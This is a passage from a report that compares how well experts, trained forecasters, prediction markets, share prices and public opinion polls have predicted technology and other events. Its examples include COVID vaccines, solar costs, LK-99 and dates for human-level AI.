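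Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied a larger set of reports and found the analysts skilful. The 2,013 forecasts that could be quantified were very well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. The study included no outsiders, so it can't show whether they would have forecast better than the analysts.

Secret information did help in at least one important case. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" and later "very high". IFP notes that Metaculus forecasters did not put the risk above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion.

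### How much evidence there is

In 2022 technicalities and colleagues looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters, or prediction markets, with experts. They separated three claims that people often conflate. They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public, which they considered almost trivial because forecasters follow the news and the public often doesn't. They were 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies on the third claim, that forecasters beat domain experts, and many of those were poor. Some compared a large crowd of forecasters with too few experts to produce a good average, and in others the experts had goals besides accuracy.

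In the best study they found, on infectious diseases, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. An unpublished extension of that study was the only work to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. IFP adds that the comparison covered 217 forecasting problems and that people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. All the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better at it than their colleagues.

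The review also estimated a 40% chance that expertise brings significant gains in complex fields such as machine learning, and suggested recruiting machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting. The estimate was a guess based on two weeks' work, but it went against the common view at the time among people interested in forecasting.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, so it provided little evidence about them. He also thought that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. His first point is correct, but if hardly anyone has compared superforecasters with domain experts, there is also no good evidence for the popular claim that superforecasters win. A year later, Leech and Yagudin still suspected that the best forecasters had an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in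 probability. They may be right, but their only crowd-against-crowd result was the 3%.

### Pandemic forecasts and vaccines

IFP reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US COVID-19 cases and deaths. It also reports that an anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings of the pandemic, but one user's warning is much weaker evidence than the result for the whole crowd.

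The general public did much worse. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. Each person made four predictions about the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic. Laypeople were less accurate and worse calibrated than the experts, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

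So a crowd of practised volunteers could beat specialists on the pandemic, even though the public did worse than the specialists. Both groups were outsiders, but the volunteers had chosen to forecast and could watch a running score, while the public were answering a pollster.

Vaccines are a better test of technology forecasting, because the question was how soon a new product would be developed and approved. In June 2020 Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine specialists for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. The specialists' typical best guess was that a vaccine would reach the general public in September or October 2021, and their typical guess for the earliest possible date was June 2021. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and every US state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021. US officials, who had been promising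 a vaccine by early 2021, were closer than the specialists. But the officials had a political interest in making that promise, so a reader in June 2020 had good reason to discount it.

A forecasting crowd did somewhat better on a related question. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) pooled monthly forecasts made between July and September 2020. The pooled forecast was accurate about when US regulators would approve a vaccine, but it underestimated how well the approved vaccines would work. This is only limited evidence that outsiders forecast better, because the pool included specialists in vaccines and infectious disease as well as trained forecasters. It also answered later than the 28 specialists, when more trial results were out, and it forecast approval rather than general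 availability.

### Cancer trials

Specialists can also struggle with questions at the centre of their own work. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2021) reports forecasts by 137 oncologists on ongoing cancer trials. Each oncologist estimated the chance that the treatment would meet the trial's main goal for five trials in their own subspecialty.

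The oncologists estimated the overall odds well, giving the trials an average chance of 34% when 40% succeeded. But they could hardly tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful trial and one unsuccessful one, they would have put the higher probability on the successful one only about 52% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Pooling their forecasts brought the score to 0.25, and a formula based on past success rates scored 0.19.

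Laypeople did not take part, so the study doesn't show that they would have done better. It does show that expertise could help only a little, because researchers run large trials when they are unsure whether a treatment works, and oncologists have already used what they know about the easy cases to decide which treatments reach that stage.

### Learning curves in energy

In energy, the specialists' main rival has been a formula. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This is Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, and a graph of it is a learning curve. If C₀ is the cost when total production is Q₀, the cost at a later total Q is

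C = C₀ (Q / Q₀)^(−b).

The exponent b sets how fast costs fall. The saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

Suppose solar panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them, and the learning rate is 20%, meaning the price falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Panels should then cost 80 cents per watt at 200 gigawatts, 64 cents at 400 and about 51 cents at 800. To put dates on these prices, a forecaster also has to predict production. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, the price after ten years is 49 cents, compared with 74 cents if it grows by 10% a year. A specialist who gets the learning rate right but underestimates demand will therefore predict far too high a price.

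A simpler rule ignores production and assumes the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this rule and Wright's law on historical data for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the simpler rule close behind. When production grows at a steady rate, the two give nearly the same answer, which makes it hard to tell whether making more panels lowers the price or lower prices increase sales.

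In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such formulas with specialists. They took surveys in which specialists had given probability ranges for the future cost of energy technologies, and used the formulas to make forecasts from the cost data. The formulas did better overall when checked against 2019 costs, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology.

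The largest errors concerned solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that specialists use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the cost of a $1.00 system would fall to 77 cents at the average projected rate, 54 cents at 6%, and 20 cents at the actual rate.

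Modellers often project what would happen under a given policy without expecting that policy, so a model's projection is not quite the same as a specialist's personal forecast. This difference could explain why many of the 2,905 projections were low, but it is a poor explanation for why all of them were.

Wind specialists who were asked for their personal forecasts made a smaller error in the same direction. In 2015 Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). The typical forecast was that the cost of wind power would fall by 24–30% by 2030, depending on the type of turbine. Costs fell much faster over the next five years. When Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the survey for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021), the specialists expected costs in 2050 to be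 about half what the earlier group had forecast. In the first survey, a small group the researchers had identified as leading experts expected larger falls than the rest, so deeper expertise seems to have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

None of these energy studies included superforecasters or the general public. They show that someone with a spreadsheet and a long series of prices could have beaten the average specialist on solar power, but they would have needed to know which series to extend. The people who test learning curves are themselves specialists in the statistics of technological change.

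The curves work best for small, mass-produced products such as solar panels and batteries. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, became more expensive in several countries as builders gained experience. XPT forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic, unlike those for solar. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reported that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants had barely changed in a year, and that offshore wind had become slightly more expensive. One flat year does not break a trend that has lasted for decades, but a forecaster who had extended the 15% annual fall of the 2010s would by then have been too optimistic.

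## Prediction markets and share prices as forecasts of technology

If there had been a prediction market in 2010 on the cost of solar power in 2020, someone who extended the cost trend could have bet against people who trusted the specialists' models, and those bets would have moved the market price towards the trend line. Economists expect market prices to be accurate because of this kind of betting, but it works only if the people who know better have enough money to move the price and are willing to wait for the payout.

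### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an airline flies passengers in an electric plane by the end of the year. A trader who puts the chance at 40% can buy 100 contracts for $30 and expect them to be worth $40. The expected profit is $10, though the trader will actually gain $70 or lose $30. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 40 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 20% can bet the other way by paying 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the flight does not happen.

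The market price may differ from what most traders believe. The economist Charles Manski showed that limited budgets can push the price of an unlikely event above the median trader's belief (described in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013). Suppose 70 traders give a breakthrough a 5% chance, 30 traders give it 60%, and each stakes one dollar on contracts that pay $1. At 30 cents, the enthusiasts' $30 buys 100 contracts, and the sceptics' $70 buys 100 on the other side at 70 cents each. The market therefore settles at 30%, although most of its traders believe the chance is 5%. Other economists have shown that, under different assumptions about risk and information, the price can err in either direction.

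Errors in market prices are harder to correct when bets take years to pay out. Suppose an event five years away has a 2% chance, a savings account pays 4% a year, and the market pays no interest on deposits. A bet against the event has a 98% chance of paying $1, but a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today, so the bet is worth about 80 cents. A trader who knows the true chance does better with the savings account unless the price of the event is above about 20 cents. A price of 15 cents could persist for years even if every well-informed trader knew it was far too high.

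Successful traders seem to avoid questions that take a long time to resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) describes a play-money tournament with 999 participants, in which the top performers favoured markets that closed quickly so that they could reinvest their winnings. Long waits are a particular problem for forecasts of advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), puts prediction markets' central dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. The report defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

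Fees have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since nobody gains by correcting a one-cent error if trading costs two cents. Thin trading is another problem, because a single order can move the price a long way. But in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the economist Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock of the forecasting tournaments) studied sports and financial contracts on the exchange TradeSports and found that markets where it was easier to trade were no more accurate, and sometimes less. One possible reason is that some traders leave standing offers without realising that better-informed people will accept them, which slows the price's response to news.

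Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on American football games and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But football games finish within hours, so this result is weak evidence about whether people will keep a play-money price up to date for ten years.

### Markets on science and technology

The Foresight Exchange was a play-money site where people traded claims about future science, such as when scientists would find a cure for AIDS. David Pennock and other computer scientists at the NEC Research Institute checked its prices against what happened. According to Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points*, claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80%. The group's technical report, *The Power of Play* (2000), concludes that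 such games can provide some of the same benefits to society as real markets.

That is good calibration, but it does not show that the traders knew more than scientists, since the researchers did not ask scientists to price the same claims. The researchers could also check only claims that had already been settled, so the slowest questions, such as distant medical cures, were the least likely to be included.

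SciCast was a much larger project. IARPA, which also sponsored the geopolitical tournament, funded it from 2013 to 2015 to build the world's largest prediction market for science and technology. Users forecast, for example, when somebody would demonstrate a working graphene-based nano-antenna and whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. If all the questions had been open at once, each would have received a new forecast only every four days on average.

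To cope with such thin trading, SciCast used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Its payments follow the log score. A user who moves the probability of an event from p to x receives

b · ln(x / p) points if the event happens, and

b · ln((1 − x) / (1 − p)) points if it does not,

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. With b at 100, a user who raises the probability from 20% to 30% gains about 41 points if the event happens and loses about 13 if it does not. If the user really believes 30%, the expected gain is 2.8 points, and since the log score is strictly proper, no other probability would give a higher one. People therefore have a reason to trade even when nobody else is active that day.

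SciCast's users mainly played for points. Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* says independent testing found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. That was the best result, and the typical advantage may have been much smaller. IARPA also describes the participants as scientists and engineers, so if SciCast was as accurate as IARPA believed, this was mostly a success for a crowd of experts.

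### Company markets against in-house experts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz provide the most direct comparison between markets and named experts. They studied markets inside Google, Ford and the basic-materials company Koch Industries. Google had 1,465 traders in 270 markets, Ford had 902 in 149, and Koch had 57 in 1,345. For some of these markets, they could compare the price with an expert's forecast made at about the same time.

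| Subject of forecast | Expert forecast | Evidence | Market's mean squared error relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: weekly car sales | Official company forecast | 6 models over 13 weeks | 74% |
| Google: demand for products | Ranges set by an expert | 52 markets | 73% |
| Koch: economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 185 markets | 92% |
| Koch: economic figures | A single even-odds threshold | 296 markets | 91% |

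The market had the smaller error every time. At Google, though, the experts may not have been trying hard. The organisers would ask someone such as the Gmail product manager to divide the possible numbers of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated the midpoint of the middle range as the manager's forecast. Traders could see these ranges before they bet, so they started from the expert's opinion and only had to improve on it. Koch's traders had the same advantage.

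Ford's comparison is fairer. Sales forecasting was a serious job there, few traders could see the official forecast, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the market's price from just before that forecast came out. But with only 78 forecasts, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. A statistical combination of the two gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, which suggests Ford's forecaster knew some things the traders didn't.

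These markets don't show laypeople beating experts either. Ford admitted only staff from relevant departments, and Koch's organiser hand-picked the participants. The comparison was mostly between the pooled views of many knowledgeable employees and the view of a single knowledgeable employee, which favours the market. Forecasting car sales and economic statistics is also rather different from forecasting new technology.

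Google's markets on whether projects would finish on time are closer to technology forecasting, and their traders were too optimistic. After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on the best outcome for the company were overpriced by about 24 cents on the dollar, compared with 10 cents across all the markets where they could identify a good outcome. Ford's employees made a similar mistake when they traded on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group. They overpriced features that divided staff, and those features apparently never succeeded with the public.

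Even so, the prices could give managers unwelcome news. Google had tried for six quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and its traders had bet heavily against success. A senior executive joked to staff that the "lack of brown-nosing" was shocking, then changed the plans, and Google filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned of four cases at different companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble for a project.

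### The superconductor that wasn't

In July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure, which no known material does. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probability that others would confirm the claim reached somewhere between 40% and 60% on the play-money site Manifold and on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. By late August it had fallen to between 5% and 10%, because the material did not conduct as claimed.

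Physicists had expressed doubts within days. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* quotes James Hamlin of the University of Florida, who thought one of the magnetic measurements looked odd. Doug Natelson of Rice University noticed during the interview that the two papers plotted the same magnetic data on scales that differed by a factor of about 7,000. He said such results often come to nothing.

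The prices support the view that specialists did better here, although neither physicist gave a probability that could be scored. If a specialist had said 5% when the market stood at 45%, the specialist's Brier score would have been 0.0025 and the market's 0.2025 (lower is better). That view partly reflects hindsight, since laboratories in several countries thought the claim plausible enough to test, and even a low probability of a revolutionary material can justify that work.

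The sites' questions also differed. Polymarket's rules, reproduced in Scrapbox's *Polymarket*, required replication by two independent teams by the end of 2023. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) allowed another year. Its creator also kept the right to consult experts, follow Wikipedia, or settle the market at a probability if the experts disagreed, so traders there had to predict the creator's decision as well as the physics. Astral Codex Ten attributed the lower figure on Metaculus's most popular question mainly to stricter rules.

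Three markets were all far too high, which different rules can't explain. The identities of the traders suggest a better explanation. On Manifold, the largest bets against LK-99 came from superforecasters and people with the best trading records, while the largest bets in favour came from people without such records. In a comment on the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, a Manifold employee who made the site's largest profit on the question said that newcomers from Twitter outweighed the experienced traders for about a week. About twice as many people bet on LK-99 as against it, but the sceptics staked roughly three times as much each.

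By the reasoning in Manski's example, the price would have been 67% if every trader had staked the same amount. With the sceptics each staking three times as much as the others, it would have been 40%, close to the actual price. The experienced traders reduced the error but did not have enough money to remove it. Most of them were not physicists, so skilled generalists also beat the wider crowd.

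The famous LK-99 case fits a broader finding about crowds. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a large forecasting competition to compare a prediction market with teams whose members stated their probabilities. The two methods were equally accurate, and small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger crowds. Choosing the right participants seems to have mattered more than having them trade.

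### What share prices have revealed

Share prices can contain forecasts that nobody set out to collect. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, tried to identify the secret material used in the new hydrogen bomb. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. The bomb did use lithium, and RAND withdrew his paper and destroyed it. The economist Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in 2014 and found that the shares had risen 48% within three weeks of the first large test in March 1954, and 461% over the year.

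An outsider to weapons physics had therefore worked out an important secret from public prices. But the buyers who raised the price may have included people who knew about the bomb or the government's orders for lithium. Alchian was also lucky that a small company made the material. If a conglomerate with dozens of other products had supplied it, the orders would hardly have moved its share price.

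Investors reacted even faster when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the share prices of its four main contractors. By the end of the day of the disaster, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen by about 12%, while the other three had fallen by about 3%. An official commission reported in June that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed. Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that insiders had caused Thiokol's fall by selling.

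Investors identified the cause months before the commission did, but only after the accident. The only forecast came from specialists at Thiokol, whose engineers warned the night before the launch that cold weather could damage the seals. Managers overruled them. Like LK-99, the case is well known because of how it turned out.

Commodity prices provide a more systematic test. Collins's *Prediction markets* describes a 1984 study in which the economist Richard Roll found that orange juice futures prices often predicted Florida's weather better than the official forecasts did. Frost damages oranges, so traders had money at stake on every cold night. They could also start from the official forecast, just as Google's traders could start from the product managers' ranges.

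### Interest rates and transformative AI

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied the same approach to AI in 2023. If people expect to be far richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest. If people expect to be dead soon, they also have less reason to save. Either belief about AI should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simplified form,

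r = ρ + θg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's general impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

With an impatience of 1% and a θ of 1, the real interest rate is 3% if people expect ordinary growth of 2% a year. It is 31% if they expect AI to raise growth to 30%, and 8% if they expect ordinary growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% in early 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether wonderful or disastrous, within about thirty years.

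This is a forecast from people with a lot of money at stake, but the inference has several weak points. The formula assumes that ordinary savers share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, as might people who are less certain about the future, and this would push rates down. Investors who expect an AI boom can also buy shares in chip makers without selling any bonds. The incentive to correct a mistaken price is also weak, because someone who bets on extinction can't collect afterwards. They can only borrow and spend the money beforehand, and few lenders offer large loans for that.

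Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect them to rise if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. In their model, the fall means that investors either expected less growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

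That result fits Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's conclusion, but it rests on a few releases over two years, when other news was also moving interest rates. The direction of the effect is hard to interpret because prices respond only to surprises. If investors had expected an even better model, an impressive release would still disappoint them.

Business investment may point the other way. Sarma and colleagues count capital spending on AI as a useful signal because it represents informed bets by people who can lose money. These investors include the companies building the technology, so their spending is partly an insider forecast. A company can also profit from a data centre without AI transforming the economy. Bond prices reflect the decisions of a wider range of investors, but most of them have no special knowledge of AI and may never have considered it when buying a thirty-year bond.

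### Today's markets and their insiders

The large prediction markets are well calibrated overall. Manifold puts its average error at 4 percentage points. The forecasting company Hypermind (2026) reports an average gap of about one point between probability and outcome when its forecasts are grouped into five-point bands. These are the companies' own figures, and they combine many subjects. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared groups of forecasters on early AI benchmark questions, Hypermind's did worst because they badly underestimated progress on one test. Overall calibration is therefore not much help in judging a price about AI.

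Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found in 2025 that low-priced contracts on Kalshi paid out less often than their prices implied. Many contracts on dramatic claims about technology trade in that range, so their prices may overstate the odds.

Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, published in June 2026, compared several market prices with specialists' views. Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record and Kalshi gave it 32%, close to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection of 28%. Polymarket also gave a quantum computer a 16% chance of breaking a Bitcoin key by the end of 2027, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought was probably too optimistic. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket's probability of a declared pandemic that year rose to 19% before falling to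 5%, although a specialist called the risk "very, very low". The price seems to have followed the excitement, as with LK-99.

Markets can also be accurate because some traders already know the answer. Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before the Nobel committee awarded her the 2025 Peace Prize. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which looked for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, often from new accounts that cashed out and disappeared. Of the accounts it identified, 152 had bet on military events and won 97.2% of the time on average, making about $8 million. Uninformed gamblers would have won about a third of such bets at most. If the group selected accounts partly because they had won, the figure overstates their success, but luck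 still probably doesn't explain so many wins.

Those bets concerned wars, but AI markets offer similar opportunities. Staff at an AI company know when it plans to release a model and how well the model does on benchmarks, and outsiders can trade contracts on both. Other traders can then copy an unusually large bet. Landymore describes two people who staked $200,000 and $100,000 after a suspicious account had bet on American military action in Iran. Such copying moves the price towards the truth even though the copiers have no information of their own.

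When insiders' trades make a market price more accurate, the public gets a better forecast, but the forecasting skill is the insiders'. To credit laypeople with a market's success, researchers would need to know who made the profitable trades. Public markets rarely reveal this, but Google's internal data did. People working on a project, and their friends, made 10% of the trades in markets about it. They tended to be too optimistic and made no reliable profit. The traders who did better were long-serving software engineers at headquarters, who understood the company's technology but were mostly betting on other people's projects.

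## What the general public has predicted in opinion polls

Polls are the best record of what laypeople, as opposed to enthusiasts, have expected from technology, because they include people who had never thought about the question before being asked. Traders in a prediction market have chosen to take part and usually think they know something about the question.

Most polls report the share of people who expect an event, not the probability they assign to it. If every American raised their estimate of the chance of a Moon landing from 40% to 60%, the share expecting one would rise from 0% to 100%. A poll result of 15% therefore can't be used to calculate a Brier score, but it does show whether most people expected the event.

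### Rockets, atomic trains and cures

In late 1949 Gallup asked Americans about the next 50 years. Only 15% thought that "men in rockets will be able to reach the moon", according to Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* (2026). But 64% expected trains and airplanes to run on atomic power, and 88% expected a cure for cancer. The majority was too pessimistic about reaching the moon and too optimistic about the other two. The blog post *A cure for cancer?* (2013) compares the cancer figure with later polls.

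Public expectations of a Moon landing then rose as the engineering advanced. The share expecting a landing within 50 years rose to 38% by about 1954. In 1957, around 40% expected one within about 25 years, while 14% gave answers the pollsters filed under "never, silly". By 1959, after the first satellite, more than half the country expected a landing within 20 years, according to the Roper Center's *Polls of Future Past* (2015). The majority was right ten years before the landing, but by then two governments were openly spending heavily on rockets.

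The table adds later questions from the Roper Center's collection and a 1998 Gallup poll about life in 2025, which Evans and Saad describe in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*.

| Asked | Deadline | Prediction | Share expecting it | Outcome by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 1999 | Men in rockets reach the Moon | 15% | Yes, in 1969 |
| 1949 | 1999 | Trains and airplanes run on atomic power | 64% | No |
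| 1949 | 1999 | Cure for cancer | 88% | No |
| 1965 | 1985 | Cure for the common cold | 48% | No |
| 1969 | 1990 | People living on the Moon | 18% | No |
| 1969 | 1990 | Cure for cancer | 70% | No |
| 1996 | 2006 | Male birth-control pill | 80% | No |
| 1998 | 2025 | Cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| 1998 | 2025 | Cure for AIDS | 60% | No |
| 1998 | 2025 | People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No |
| 1998 | 2025 | Space travel common for ordinary Americans | 29% | No |
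| 1999 | 2020 | Computers and telephones are wireless | 63% | Yes |

The majority was right about four of these twelve, while someone who said no to everything would have been right about ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because pollsters tend to ask about dramatic inventions, most of which don't arrive on time, and three of the twelve are about cancer. The people Gallup polled in 1998 did better on social change. WTOP's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) lists a Black president and legal, commonplace gay marriage among the majority's successes, though most people also wrongly expected a woman president.

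The public outdid the specialists on one question about space. In 1964, RAND's panels predicted a permanent Moon base by 1984. In 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, only 18% of Americans expected people to be living on the Moon in 1990. The public had the advantage of answering later, and perhaps didn't need to know much about rockets or budgets. Most Americans had been wrong in 1949 because of the same instinct that life on the Moon was far-fetched.

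Optimism about curing cancer has lasted longest. Since 1949, pollsters have repeatedly asked whether there will be a cure, with deadlines from 10 to 100 years away, and more people say yes when the deadline is further off. After adjusting for this, *A cure for cancer?* finds a clear decline in the share expecting a cure, though a substantial majority still does. Japan's experts were optimistic too, and kept postponing the date by which they expected metastasis to be preventable. The phrase "a cure for cancer" is vague, because cancer is many diseases and doctors can already cure some of them.

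Polls about a cure for the common cold don't clearly show that the public learned from failed predictions. In 1989, after the 20 years in the 1965 question had run out, only 23% expected a cure by 2000. But the 1989 question allowed 11 years instead of 20, which would have lowered the figure anyway, and in 1998, 45% expected a cure in the new century.

### Expectations for 2050

In 1999 and 2010, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether certain events would definitely happen, probably happen, probably not happen or definitely not happen by the middle of the century. Pew's headline figures combine the first two answers, which makes people sound surer than they were. In *Life in 2050* (2010), 71% expected a cure for cancer within 40 years, but only 18% said "definitely". The combined figure was 81% in *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999), when the forecast covered 50 years.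 Between the two polls, the share expecting a crewed landing on Mars fell from 76% to 63%.

Most of these predictions have more than twenty years left, but one has already come true. In the 2010 Pew poll, 81% expected "computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being", including 28% who were definite about it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its successors met that description decades before the deadline. Japan's national survey of experts in 2010 had no topic that mentioned AI. The prediction about conversation is the public's best result on AI, though the 40-year deadline did not require anyone to know when the breakthrough would come, and films had featured talking computers for decades.

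Changes in wording seem to have affected the answers considerably. In 1998, 61% of Americans told Gallup that people would routinely live to 100 by 2025. In 2010, Pew allowed 40 years and asked only whether many more people would live to 100, but its interviewers also read out the alternative that about as many would do so as now. Only 42% said many more would. The recession may have made people more pessimistic, but an ordinary-sounding alternative is also easier to choose when an interviewer has just read it out.

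Sizeable minorities of the public have predicted dramatic events and inventions in polls. In a 2010 poll, 31% said an asteroid would definitely or probably hit the Earth by 2050, and 42% said scientists would be able to read people's thoughts from brain scans. The brain-scan prediction was more common among people who had not attended college (50%) than among college graduates (31%), who are likelier to know the science. In 2014, 41% told Pew that people would be able to teleport objects within 50 years. Scott Keeter, Pew's director of survey research, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Will America Look Like in 2050?* that if the country has a national religion, "the closest thing to it is faith in technology".

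### Dates for human-level AI

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*.

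To turn these answers into a date, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities, averaged the curves, and found that the average crossed 50% in 2026. The same procedure gave a date of 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

The Sentience Institute, a US research group, got even earlier dates from its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Researchers surveyed that year gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

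The public's date of 2026 has nearly passed, and machines do not yet do almost all economically relevant tasks better than people, since many of those tasks are physical. But if such machines arrive before the middle of 2043, halfway between 2026 and 2061, the public's date will have been the closer one.

### Do the early dates show foresight?

Even if the public turns out to be closer, its earlier record is a reason for caution. In the table of older polls, a majority expected seven of the ten things that failed to arrive in time and only one of the two that did. Twelve questions are too few for a firm estimate, but they provide no evidence that public confidence predicts what will happen. People who expected a male pill within ten years might well have said the same of intelligent machines, regardless of the state of research.

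The AIMS dates cannot be scored because the institute deliberately left its terms undefined, to learn what people understood by them. Respondents seem to have understood them differently from specialists, since the median respondent expected general intelligence three years before human-level AI, and many specialists treat the two as much the same. One in five respondents also believed some AI systems were already sentient. The two-year forecast expired in 2025, and someone who considers a good chatbot to be general intelligence could say it was correct.

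Definitions may matter for Zhang and Dafoe's result too. Their respondents were asked about machines better than the median person at almost all tasks, whereas the researchers were asked about machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference could explain a 35-year gap, and they pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which other Americans gave a median 44% chance that AI with the intelligence of "an average human being" would exist by 2027. But that standard is also easier than the researchers', so laypeople gave early dates under two fairly loose definitions, and neither survey used a strict one.

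A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh found a smaller gap. The median expert gave 2061 as the date by which the chance reached 50%, and the median non-expert gave 2039. These non-experts found the survey through a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

The full results count against the answer scale as another possible cause of the early dates. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* shows seven bands, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "equally likely as unlikely" in the middle. If people without an opinion had chosen the middle band for the first date they saw, ten years would have looked like the halfway point. For 2028, 20% chose the middle band, 39% chose a higher one, 27% chose a lower one, and 13% said they didn't know. Leaving out the middle group would have made the public's date earlier.

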